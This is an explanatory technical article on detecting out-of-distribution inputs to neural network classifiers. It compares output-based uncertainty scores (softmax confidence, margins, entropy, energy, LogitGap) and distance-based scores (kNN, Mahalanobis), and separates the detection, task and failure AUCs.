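# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from neural network uncertainty, and measuring detection as data is progressively retained

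## What is being detected and what is being measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, that an input comes from a different source than the model's training data. The model is usually a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and the detection signal is usually a measure of the network's uncertainty. Detection matters because a classifier returns an answer for any input. A system that can flag unfamiliar inputs can withhold its answers to them or pass them to a person.

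Researchers judge such flags mostly by a statistic called the AUC, but they use that abbreviation for three different measurements. To tell them apart, readers need some background on what a classifier computes and what can be wrong with an input.

### From an input to a class

The layers of a neural network classifier turn an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called internal features, which summarise whatever helped to separate the classes during training. A final layer combines these features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as class probabilities. For example, if a network for telling cats from dogs produces a logit of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, softmax turns these into about 0.95 and 0.05.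 The network's answer is "cat", and the larger probability, 0.95, is the softmax confidence.

The network assigns probabilities only to the listed classes, so "neither" is not a possible output. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), calls this limitation the closed set assumption. If the cat-dog network is shown an aeroplane, its two probabilities still add up to one. Both might be near 0.5, which would be a useful warning. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network may misclassify the aeroplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that distinguish cats from dogs.

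### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. The aeroplane is OOD because of a semantic shift, meaning that it belongs to a class the network never saw, so none of the network's labels is correct.

A covariate shift changes how inputs look, but each input still belongs to one of the classes the network learned. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tests a realistic case with retina photographs. The networks trained on 35,126 images from EyePACS, a collection from the United States, then classified 2,929 images from APTOS, a collection from India with different cameras, a different patient population and visibly more noise. Medical experts had graded both collections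 on the same five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The networks predicted only whether the disease had reached the moderate stage, so the same two labels cover every APTOS image.

Whether a shift is semantic depends on the label set as well as the images. In another test, Band and colleagues trained networks on images of eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. The networks only had to classify whether disease was moderate or worse, so the severe cases belonged to an existing class and the shift was covariate. If the classes had been the five disease grades, the severe cases would have belonged to new classes and the shift would have been semantic.

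The boundary of the training distribution is also unclear. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier for apes and bears that is shown apes of breeds missing from its training data. They argue that deciding what counts as an outlier is highly subjective for covariate shifts like this one. Experimenters avoid the question by counting images from one dataset as ID and images from another as OOD. Researchers define covariate shift differently. Valdenegro-Toro treats it as a synonym for "feature shift" and includes unseen classes, whereas Li, Lu and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for changes that preserve the label. The narrower definition is more helpful here because it separates inputs the network could have classified correctly from those it could not.

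### Three questions with different answers

A high uncertainty value may mean that the input comes from outside the training distribution, that the prediction is wrong, or that the correct label is ambiguous. Researchers often conflate these conditions, which can occur together but can also each occur alone.

| Input | From another distribution? | Prediction wrong? | Right label ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
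| Aeroplane shown to a cat-dog classifier | Yes | Yes, whatever the network answers | No, it is plainly an aeroplane |
| Indian retina photograph, classified correctly | Yes | No | No |
| Clear photograph of a cat, labelled "dog" | No | Yes | No |
| Photograph of two listed objects, where the network names the recorded one | No | No | Yes |

The retina photographs show that an image's origin can be a poor guide to whether a network misclassifies it. The simplest network that Band and colleagues tested, a single one with fixed weights, classified 86.2% of the Indian images correctly, against 88.6% of the in-distribution American test images. A detector that flagged all the Indian photographs and no American ones would have identified origin perfectly, but about six in seven of its flags would have fallen on correct diagnoses. It would also have missed every error the network made on the American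 images, close to 4,900 of 42,670.

Ambiguous images can also make a network uncertain. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection in which each image carries one official label, show objects from several of the listed classes. Li, Lu and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and found that networks were markedly more uncertain about them than about other ID images. This uncertainty is reasonable because more than one label is defensible, but it is unrelated to where the image came from. When the researchers used uncertainty to separate these multi-label photographs from truly OOD images, the AUC was only around 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing.

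The habit of using one score to detect both errors and OOD inputs comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which treated the two as related problems and proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for both. Correctly classified examples tended to have higher confidence than either misclassified or OOD ones. This difference holds on average, so low confidence alone is not enough to tell whether a particular input is OOD or is in-distribution but hard to classify.

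*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) divides the uncertainty of a prediction into data uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the input and which a better model cannot remove, and model uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned. Ambiguous labels belong to data uncertainty. In the survey's scheme, a bird shown to a cat-dog network belongs to model uncertainty, because the picture itself is good but belongs to a different task. Either kind can make a prediction wrong, and a score that responds to both cannot distinguish them.

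Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained ImageNet networks with 18 uncertainty methods and tested each method on three tasks: telling clean images from artificially corrupted ones, telling wrong predictions from right ones, and matching the disagreement among human annotators. The Mahalanobis method, which measures distance to the training data in the network's features, was the best at spotting corrupted images. However, it could not tell right from wrong predictions on clean images, and its scores were uncorrelated with annotator disagreement. These failures are more informative than its lead on corrupted images, because it was the only method fitted to corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage vanished one severity level up.

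*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines classifiers trained on partly wrong labels and finds a group of low-confidence ID mistakes whose scores overlap those of OOD inputs, so a detector confuses the two. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds a similar problem in language models answering questions. It reports that the usual uncertainty measures, even in combination, do not distinguish data uncertainty from model uncertainty, and that a separate classifier for ambiguous questions improved error prediction.

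Which of two networks looks better can depend on whether they are judged on detecting OOD inputs or on detecting their own mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into each other. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but its confidence was less useful for identifying its own mistakes on ordinary photographs. They propose keeping two scores with two thresholds, so that the system first decides whether an input is ID, and only then whether to trust the label.

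### Scores and thresholds

An uncertainty score assigns each input a number, with higher values meaning the input is more likely to be out-of-distribution. Softmax confidence is negated to fit this convention, since it is higher when the network is more certain. Other scores use the gap between the two largest logits (the functional margin), the distance to the training data, or the disagreement among several networks. Li, Sha and colleagues use the opposite convention, so a high value of their detection score means the input is in-distribution (ID).

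The system flags every input whose score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more OOD inputs but causes more false alarms. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, setting the threshold so that 95% of ID images went unflagged. With scores computed from the logits, more than 60% of the OOD images, on average, also went unflagged.

That figure describes a single threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a miss and a false alarm would each be. Researchers therefore usually evaluate a score across all thresholds, and they have two ways of doing so.

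One way to evaluate an uncertainty score is to measure how well it separates two groups of inputs. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means none, and anything lower means the score ranks the groups the wrong way round. The score can still fail on individual inputs when the AUC is high. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it pictures of clothing. With the spread of the class probabilities as the score, the AUC was 0.97, yet some garments got very low uncertainty and some malformed digits got high uncertainty.

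The other way is to set aside the most uncertain inputs and measure performance on the rest. The share kept is the retention fraction, and a plot of performance against it is a retention curve. Work on selective classification, such as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), uses the term coverage for the same share. In a clinic, the inputs set aside would go to a doctor. With a useful uncertainty score, accuracy should rise as more uncertain inputs are removed, while a random score should give a flat line. On American photographs, the accuracy of Band and colleagues' plain network rose from 88.6% with all inputs kept to 95.9% with only the more certain half. On Indian photographs, it rose only from 86.2% to 87.6%.

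A detector can be nearly useless for telling whether an input is ID or OOD and still be of some use for reducing prediction error. *MOOD* (2026) tests OOD detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. On average, the detectors separated ID from OOD inputs little better than chance, but removing the inputs they scored highest still reduced prediction error. Every detector in the comparison had a positive median on a scale where 0 matches random removal and 1 matches removing the inputs with the largest errors first.

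### Three AUCs

An AUC always compares two groups, so its meaning depends on which groups they are and on which number does the ranking.

| Name | The two groups | What ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUC | OOD inputs and ID inputs | The uncertainty score |
| Task AUC | Positive cases and negative cases, such as diseased and healthy eyes | The classifier's output for the positive class |
| Failure AUC | Wrong predictions and right predictions | The uncertainty score |

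The task AUC measures how well the classifier performs its task, and the uncertainty score affects it only when that score is used to decide which inputs to keep. The detection AUC requires only the source of each input. The failure AUC requires the correct labels, and the two groups it compares depend on the network, because different networks make different mistakes. The failure AUC appears under several names. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports it as "error AUROC", while Jaeger and colleagues mark it with a subscript f and a footnote warning readers not to confuse it with the classification AUC.

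Jaeger and colleagues object more strongly to the detection AUC. They argue that most work on OOD detection states its main purpose as detecting a classifier's failures, but then tests whether a score can identify which dataset an input came from. This test rewards a score for not flagging the classifier's mistakes on ID inputs. The objection is fair when a classifier's errors matter, but it is weaker when the goal is to learn the input's origin, as in anomaly detection with no underlying classification task.

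In the retina study, task AUC and detection AUC differed widely for one network on one set of images. The plain network had a task AUC of 92.2% on the Indian photographs, better than its 87.4% on the American ones. Its detection AUC was 37.6%, which means that a random Indian photograph usually got a lower uncertainty score than a random American one. Either figure alone would be misleading, because the network did its task well on the Indian photographs but its uncertainty was worse than chance at detecting them.

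The phrase "AUC against data retained" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of the three is meant. Any of them can be recomputed on the inputs that remain, and the resulting curves need not move together or follow accuracy. Band and colleagues set aside the 70% of Indian photographs on which the plain network was most uncertain. On the remaining photographs, its accuracy was almost unchanged at 85.4%, but its task AUC had dropped from 92.2% to 55.4%.

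## Scoring an input from one network's outputs

The simplest uncertainty scores use only the logits that a classifier already computes for every input. They add almost no computation, and they work on a trained network even if its training data is no longer available. Five are in common use. Three of them always rank inputs in the same order when the network has two classes, but can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders when it has more.

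### Five summaries of the logits

Take a network with K classes. Let z₁ stand for its largest logit on some input, z₂ for the second largest, and so on, and let p₁, p₂ and the rest be the matching softmax probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …], with one term in the sum for each class.

Softmax confidence is p₁, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is −p₁. Papers often call this baseline MSP, for maximum softmax probability. Li, Lu and colleagues reject the whole approach but still describe MSP as highly competitive on the more demanding tests.

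The functional margin is z₁ − z₂, the highest class score minus the second highest. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) call it the confidence margin and trace its use in neural networks to a 1989 handwriting recogniser, which used it in a rule for rejecting doubtful characters.

Predictive entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how widely the network spreads its probability across classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has an equal share. The maximum logit, z₁, is taken before the softmax. Energy is −log Σ exp(zₖ). The largest logit contributes the most to that sum, so energy is a smoothed version of −z₁ and never differs from it by more than log K.

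The table applies all five scores to two made-up inputs, each with three possible classes. A higher score means a more suspicious input, so −1.7 is more suspicious than −2.0.

| Score | Formula | Logits (2, 0, 0) | Logits (2, 0.3, −5) | More suspicious input | Effect of adding c to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, negated | −p₁ | −0.79 | −0.84 | First | None |
| Functional margin, negated | −(z₁ − z₂) | −2.0 | −1.7 | Second | None |
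| Predictive entropy | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | 0.67 | 0.44 | First | None |
| Maximum logit, negated | −z₁ | −2.0 | −2.0 | Tie | Falls by c |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zₖ) | −2.24 | −2.17 | Second | Falls by c |

### Two classes, one ranking

With only two classes, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z₁) gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))).

With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the functional margin and rises with it. The cat-dog network with logits of 4 and 1 has a margin of 3, so its softmax confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.95. The two scores must have the same detection AUC, because AUC depends only on how a score ranks inputs. Entropy also has the same AUC, because with two classes it falls steadily as p₁ rises from 0.5 to 1. Reporting all three as separate methods for a two-class problem, such as the retina task, therefore repeats the same result.

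Rounding can produce a small exception. In single-precision arithmetic, a margin above about 17 gives a confidence of exactly 1, so inputs with different margins can tie on confidence. Computing the AUC from the margin avoids these ties.

The maximum logit and energy do not belong to this group even with two classes. Logits of (4, 1) and (1, −2) have the same margin and the same softmax confidence, but their largest logits differ by 3.

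### More classes, and the effect of scale

In the table, the first input has two rival classes with logits 2.0 below the winning class's. The second has one rival 1.7 below and another so far below that it hardly matters. The functional margin depends only on the closest rival, so it ranks the second input as more suspicious. Softmax confidence depends on every rival, and it ranks the first input as more suspicious because two classes 2.0 below the winner have more combined probability than one class 1.7 below. Energy, like the margin, ranks the second input as more suspicious. Raising any logit lowers the energy, so a strong rival makes an input look more familiar by this score but less familiar by softmax confidence.

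These rankings can also depend on the overall size of the logits. Multiplying both lists by three doesn't change the network's answers. The margins become 6.0 and 5.1, in the same order as before, but the softmax confidences become 0.995 and 0.994, which reverses their order.

Liang, Peng and Sun showed the effect of rescaling logits using four overlapping clusters of points, one per class, and the best possible linear classifier for them. They multiplied the classifier's logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The predictions stayed the same, but the curves of error against the share of points retained changed each time for softmax confidence and for entropy. As the multiplier grew, these curves approached the one for the functional margin. Liang and colleagues worry that, because logits have no natural scale, a researcher could make a softmax-based score look better or worse just by rescaling them.

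The formula for softmax confidence shows what happens at both extremes. With every logit multiplied by λ,

p₁ = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(z₁ − z₂)) + exp(−λ(z₁ − z₃)) + …].

When λ is very large, the term with the smallest gap is much larger than the others, so ranking by confidence becomes ranking by functional margin. The ranking depends on the average of all the gaps when λ is very small, because each exponential is then close to 1 minus the product of λ and its gap.

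Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) proposed that average as a detection score, LogitGap, in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. LogitGap averages z₁ − zⱼ over the classes ranked second to N-th. Setting N to 2 gives the functional margin, and setting it to K gives the small-scale limit of softmax confidence. When there are many classes, they set N to a fifth of the number of classes by default. They leave out the lowest logits because these are similar for ID and OOD inputs and mostly add noise.

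### Adding a constant to every logit

Adding the same number c to every logit leaves softmax confidence and entropy unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(c), which cancels. The functional margin and LogitGap do not change either, since both are built from differences between logits. The maximum logit rises by c and energy falls by c, so a positive c makes the input look more in-distribution under both scores.

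Adding a constant to all of an input's logits can change how the maximum logit and energy rank inputs only if the constant differs between inputs. The standard training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so it does not directly constrain their general level. Differences in that level between inputs may give the maximum logit and energy useful information or only add noise.

Liang, Hou and colleagues criticise softmax for discarding the absolute size of the logits. They give the example of two inputs, one with logits of 0.56, −0.98 and −0.98 and the other with 0.98, −0.63 and −0.50, which both have a softmax confidence of 0.70. However, the example does little to support LogitGap. The two lists differ mostly by an added constant, which doesn't affect LogitGap either, so its values for them are nearly the same, at 1.540 and 1.543.

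Their measurements are stronger evidence. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the top logit averaged 9.02 for ID images and 5.51 for photographs of house numbers, while the other logits averaged −0.12 and 0.84 respectively. Because the top logit was lower for house numbers and the others were higher, the average gap between them separates the two groups by more than the top logit does alone.

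### Functional and geometric margins

The functional margin has its own weakness. The final layer computes each logit by multiplying the internal features by that class's weights and adding a constant called the bias. Doubling all the weights and biases in this layer would double every functional margin without changing the input or the network's decisions.

A geometric margin corrects for the size of the weights. Liang, Peng and Sun divide each class's logit by the length of its weight vector, which gives the signed distance in feature space from the input to the surface where that logit is zero. Their geometric margin is the largest of these distances minus the second largest. This correction can change which class ranks first. Suppose class A has a logit of 6 and a weight vector of length 3, while class B has a logit of 4 and a weight vector of length 1. Class A ranks first by logit, with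 a functional margin of 2, but class B ranks first by distance (4 versus 2), with a geometric margin of 2.

This still differs from the distance in feature space to the boundary where the network's answer changes, which is the functional margin divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. Neither quantity measures how much the original photograph would have to change to change the answer.

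The two margins performed similarly well in most of the tests. Those tests mix misclassified inputs with OOD ones and measure the errors that remain after rejection, so the good results are not evidence about detection AUC.

### How much the choice of score matters

In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) compare detectors directly on UIMNET, a test-bed they built. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes by visual similarity, trained networks on 266 classes from one side, and used 266 from the other as OOD. Both groups come from the same collection, so the shift is semantic, and a detector cannot succeed by noticing a different camera or image format.

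Three of their measures use only the softmax probabilities. "Largest" is softmax confidence, "Entropy" is predictive entropy, and "Gap" is p₁ − p₂. All three did better than the other measures, and Entropy was clearly the best. For a single network with standard training, Entropy had a detection AUC of 0.811 on ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and 0.869 on the larger ResNet-50. Gap's AUCs were 0.775 and 0.822. Measures based on how sensitive the output is to small changes in the image, or on the average prediction over altered copies of it, stayed below 0.7 on the same networks.

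Gap subtracts probabilities, whereas the functional margin subtracts logits, so the two scores can rank inputs differently. For the two inputs in the table above, Gap is 0.68 and 0.69, which makes the first slightly more suspicious, but the functional margin ranks the second as more suspicious. UIMNET's result for Gap is therefore not a test of the functional margin.

The number of classes plausibly explains entropy's lead. Two images can have the same softmax confidence, say 0.5, but very different entropies. If the other half of the probability sits on a single class, as it might for a dog that could be either of two breeds, the entropy is 0.69. If it is spread evenly over 200 classes, the entropy is 3.34.

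On the same test-bed, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz also divided the logits by a temperature, a single number fitted so that the probabilities better matched the actual labels. On ResNet-50, this lowered the AUC for Entropy only from 0.869 to 0.864. The problem that Liang, Peng and Sun describe was therefore small here, but this does not refute them, because a fitted temperature is a milder change than multiplying by 40.

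LogitGap's advantage also depends on the network. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its average AUC across five OOD datasets was 0.8465, against 0.8462 for softmax confidence, a negligible difference. On CLIP, which labels images by comparing them with written class names, Liang, Hou and colleagues report AUCs of 0.792 for LogitGap, 0.772 for softmax confidence and 0.770 for the maximum logit, with ImageNet as the ID data.

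They also varied N on CLIP, with 100 ImageNet classes as ID. They measured the miss rate, which is the share of OOD images that go unflagged when the threshold leaves 95% of ID images unflagged. Papers call this the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, because they count "in-distribution" as the positive answer. A score with no information would have a miss rate of 95%. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of OOD photographs, the miss rate was 75.5% when LogitGap compared the winner with as few other classes as possible, 42.8% with about a fifth of the classes, and 50.6% with nearly all of them. Using the runner-up alone evidently worked poorly on this model. Softmax confidence missed 50.0%, almost the same as LogitGap over nearly all classes, as the small-scale limit predicts, since CLIP's raw outputs all lie between −1 and 1.

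Two scores can have almost the same AUC but perform quite differently at the threshold used in practice. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence and the maximum logit had average AUCs of 0.898 and 0.899, but their miss rates were 37% and 48%.

### High confidence far from the data

All scores that depend on differences between logits share a weakness that comes from how most networks work. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with a step that keeps positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero.

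Now take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight ray away from the origin:

1. Each unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Along the ray, this is a straight-line function of α.
2. A straight line that is not flat crosses zero once at most, so each unit switches on or off at most once and then stays that way. After the last switch, every output of the first layer is a straight-line function of α.
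3. The second layer now receives straight-line functions, so the same reasoning applies to it, and then to every later layer.
4. The network has a finite number of units. Beyond some value of α no unit switches again, and each logit has the form aₖα + bₖ, a slope times α plus a constant.

If class 1 has a steeper slope than all the others, its lead over class j is (a₁ − aⱼ)α + (b₁ − bⱼ), which grows without limit as α increases. Softmax confidence then approaches 1 and entropy approaches 0, so the network appears more certain as the input moves further from the training data. In a two-class network, margins of 1, 5 and 10 correspond to confidences of 0.73, 0.993 and 0.99995.

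The exception is when two or more classes tie for the steepest slope. The gaps between them then settle at fixed values, and confidence levels off below 1. An exact tie is unlikely unless something forces it, such as all the relevant units switching off, which makes every slope zero. With the maximum logit or energy, the input instead looks increasingly familiar if the steepest slope is positive and increasingly suspicious if it is negative.

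Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that magnifying an input in this way can push a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, accept the result but point out that "far from the training data" here means magnified without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph can't be magnified indefinitely, and a simple check can reject values outside the permitted range. The theorem does not cover unfamiliar pictures with ordinary pixel values, which are harder to detect. It applies more directly to data without natural limits, such as some sensor readings.

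### Why softmax confidence still works fairly well

Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence detected out-of-distribution inputs with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.99 across image datasets and network designs. Methods built specifically to capture this kind of uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. Most of the more recent results above fall in the same range as these 2021 figures. Pearce and colleagues attribute their results to two side effects of ordinary training.

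An OOD input is flagged only if it lands closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all the training data does. The arrangement of the classes in the final layer determines how much room there is near those boundaries. Pearce and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the training loss is lowest when the final layer's weight vectors for all classes have the same length and point as far from each other as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is then −1/(K − 1), which means 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. This arrangement also enlarges the low-confidence region. The networks they inspected came reasonably close to this arrangement, although the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in more similar directions. Weight vectors of similar length would also explain why Liang, Peng and Sun saw so little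 difference between their two margins, since dividing every logit by roughly the same number barely affects the ranking.

They tested whether this arrangement mattered by fixing the final-layer weights of a small network in various patterns and training the rest of it on three handwritten digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the version with evenly spread weights and the one that learned its own had a high AUC for detecting pictures of clothing.

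The other side effect happens in the earlier layers. Training rewards a network only for extracting patterns that distinguish its classes, so the network acts as a filter for them. An unfamiliar image usually lacks these patterns or has them in combinations that never occurred in training. Ignoring the bias, a class's logit is the length of its weight vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Missing patterns shorten the feature vector, which shrinks all the logits together and flattens the probabilities. Unfamiliar combinations reduce the cosine for the best-matching class, which also lowers confidence when the weight vectors are evenly spread. Pearce and colleagues measured the feature vector's length and this cosine in ResNet-18 networks trained on several datasets, and both tended to be lower for OOD images.

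The low-dimensional pictures that textbooks use to show confidence growing with distance are a poor guide to deep image networks. In those pictures, an unfamiliar point is still far from the middle when it reaches the softmax, but the filter in a deep network usually moves it back towards the middle, where no class has a clearly higher probability than the others.

This account covers only standard image collections with few ambiguous labels, and it excludes images deliberately altered to fool the network. It also implies that detection will fail when an unfamiliar input happens to contain a class's distinguishing patterns, because that input will pass through the filter. When Pearce and colleagues examined the errors of softmax confidence, they found that runaway extrapolation caused fewer of them than overlap between ID and OOD inputs in the final features. Networks pretrained on a larger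 collection showed less overlap.

### Uncertainty about the label

Li, Lu and colleagues draw a much harsher conclusion from the same overlap, arguing that adjusting the formula cannot fix output-based scores. These scores measure uncertainty about which of the listed labels fits an input, but OOD detection requires the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Training a classifier does not tie these two quantities together. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks need not learn what makes a dog different from both. If an OOD input has the same features as an ID input, it also has the same logits, and no score computed from them can separate the two.

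They demonstrate the failure in both directions. For familiar inputs with high label uncertainty, the evidence is an AUC of about 0.6 for separating multi-label ImageNet photographs from OOD images. Those photographs were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the figure does not estimate performance on a typical mixture of inputs.

The opposite failure is an OOD input that the network labels with confidence. In a small demonstration, a network trained on photographs of cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, and its confidence in them covered the same range as its confidence in real trucks. In a larger test, ImageNet networks were shown the "Striped" class from Textures, a collection of surface patterns. Softmax confidence, maximum logit, energy and entropy all detected these images about as well as guessing. Stripes may be especially hard to detect because they help to identify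 several ImageNet animals. The class was also picked out for its bad result, so it is weak evidence about the other classes. The networks generally missed fewer images from Textures as a whole than from the other OOD sets.

In their broader test of 14 ImageNet networks on three OOD collections, softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images. Larger networks did better but still missed many OOD images. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains only classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000, softmax confidence missed 83% of the images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a far larger model pretrained on images from across the internet.

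Miss rates like these depend heavily on the set-up. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with nature photographs from iNaturalist as the OOD data, Li, Lu and colleagues report that softmax confidence missed 70%. Liang, Hou and colleagues report 30% for the same architecture and an OOD set of the same name. The difference must come from the training, the selection of images or how misses were counted, and it is larger than any difference between scores in either paper. The figure of 66.5% therefore shows that high miss rates are common, but it may not hold in other set-ups.

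The language experiment used BART, a text model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on its own test data, which covers many kinds of writing. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, all four scores missed 95% to 96% of the pairs, no better than a random score. On QNLI, which pairs questions with passages from Wikipedia, they missed 83% to 88%. The SNLI result is less bad than it looks because its pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data. The shift is therefore covariate, and high confidence is justified if the model handles the captions correctly.

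Several remedies change the training but keep an output-based score. Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes when it sees them. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, and that it cut accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. Liang, Hou and colleagues found that, with softmax confidence as the score, outlier exposure raised the AUC from 0.889 to 0.993 on one set of small photographs but lowered it from 0.926 to 0.906 on handwritten digits.

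Adding an explicit "anything else" class has the same limitation. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Training first on a very large collection helps more reliably, though some of the gain can be misleading when the test images come from that same collection. Softmax confidence did especially well on ImageNet-OOD for networks that had already trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

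The argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that a score with a good AUC on one OOD dataset will do as well on others. It does not show that the scores are useless, and the results of Pearce and colleagues are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. How often label uncertainty accompanies unfamiliarity depends on which unfamiliar inputs the network receives.

Covariate shift is also hard to detect from the output because engineers design networks, and alter their training images, so that the output stays the same when lighting, position or camera changes. The better this works, the less useful the output is for detecting such a change. The plain retina network fits this pattern, since it was accurate on the Indian photographs but could not detect them.

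## Scoring an input by its distance to the training data

An uncertainty score computed from the outputs can use only the information that survives the final layer. A ResNet-18, for example, turns each image into 512 internal features. If the network has ten classes, the final layer reduces these to ten logits, and the logits stay exactly the same when the features move in any of at least 502 independent directions. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot that logit-based scores share. Distance-based scores use the features directly:

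1. Pass every training image through the trained network and record its features, usually the ones that enter the final layer.
2. Store these features, or a summary such as the mean for each class.
3. Pass the new input through the same network.
4. Measure how far its features lie from the stored ones. This distance is the uncertainty score.

The procedure needs no retraining and no examples of OOD inputs. Unlike the output-based scores, it needs the training data or a previously computed summary of it.

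Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two pictures show similar things, though it is simpler to compute than distance between a classifier's features. Shifting a finely striped picture sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values, while pictures of two different animals against the same white background can have mostly identical pixels. Similarly, Li, Lu and colleagues note that models that learn the distribution of raw images tend to pick up low-level correlations between pixels rather than what the images contain. A classifier's features discard much of this pixel-level detail, but they may also discard whatever makes an OOD input different.

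### Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance

Let h(x) stand for the features of input x. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest stored feature vector, h₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single odd training image can make a strange input look familiar. A larger k reduces this risk because several training images must be close to the input. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, used k = 5 for handwritten digits and k = 10 for small photographs, and found similar performance over a range of k values.

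Many versions first scale every feature vector to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so it gives the same ranking as the cosine distance used in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026). Scaling is a disadvantage for greatly magnified inputs, where softmax confidence approaches 1. As an input is magnified, its unscaled features normally keep moving away from the training data, but their direction converges, so the scaled distance levels off.

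The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2018, replaces the stored vectors with a summary. It uses the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features vary around their class means in every direction. The distance to class c is

d_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

and the score is the smallest such distance over all classes. Strictly, this is a squared distance, but taking the square root would not change the ranking. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against the variation that is normal in its direction.

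Suppose a network has two features and a single class centred on (0, 0). The first feature has a variance of 16, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Point | Features | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | 6 | 36/16 = 2.25 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 9/1 = 9 |

A is more suspicious than B by Euclidean distance but less suspicious by Mahalanobis distance. If the class follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, about 32% of its members have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, but only about 1% have a larger one than B.

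### Correcting the Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed, with the same covariance for all classes. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) report that the score missed 58.2% of the OOD photographs in NINCO with SwinV2-B, an ImageNet network whose features badly violate these assumptions. It missed only 31.3% with a less accurate classifier whose features fitted them better.

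They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In SwinV2-B, this length varied far more within and between classes than the assumptions allow, and inputs with short vectors got low scores whether they were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the score could miss these obvious outliers.

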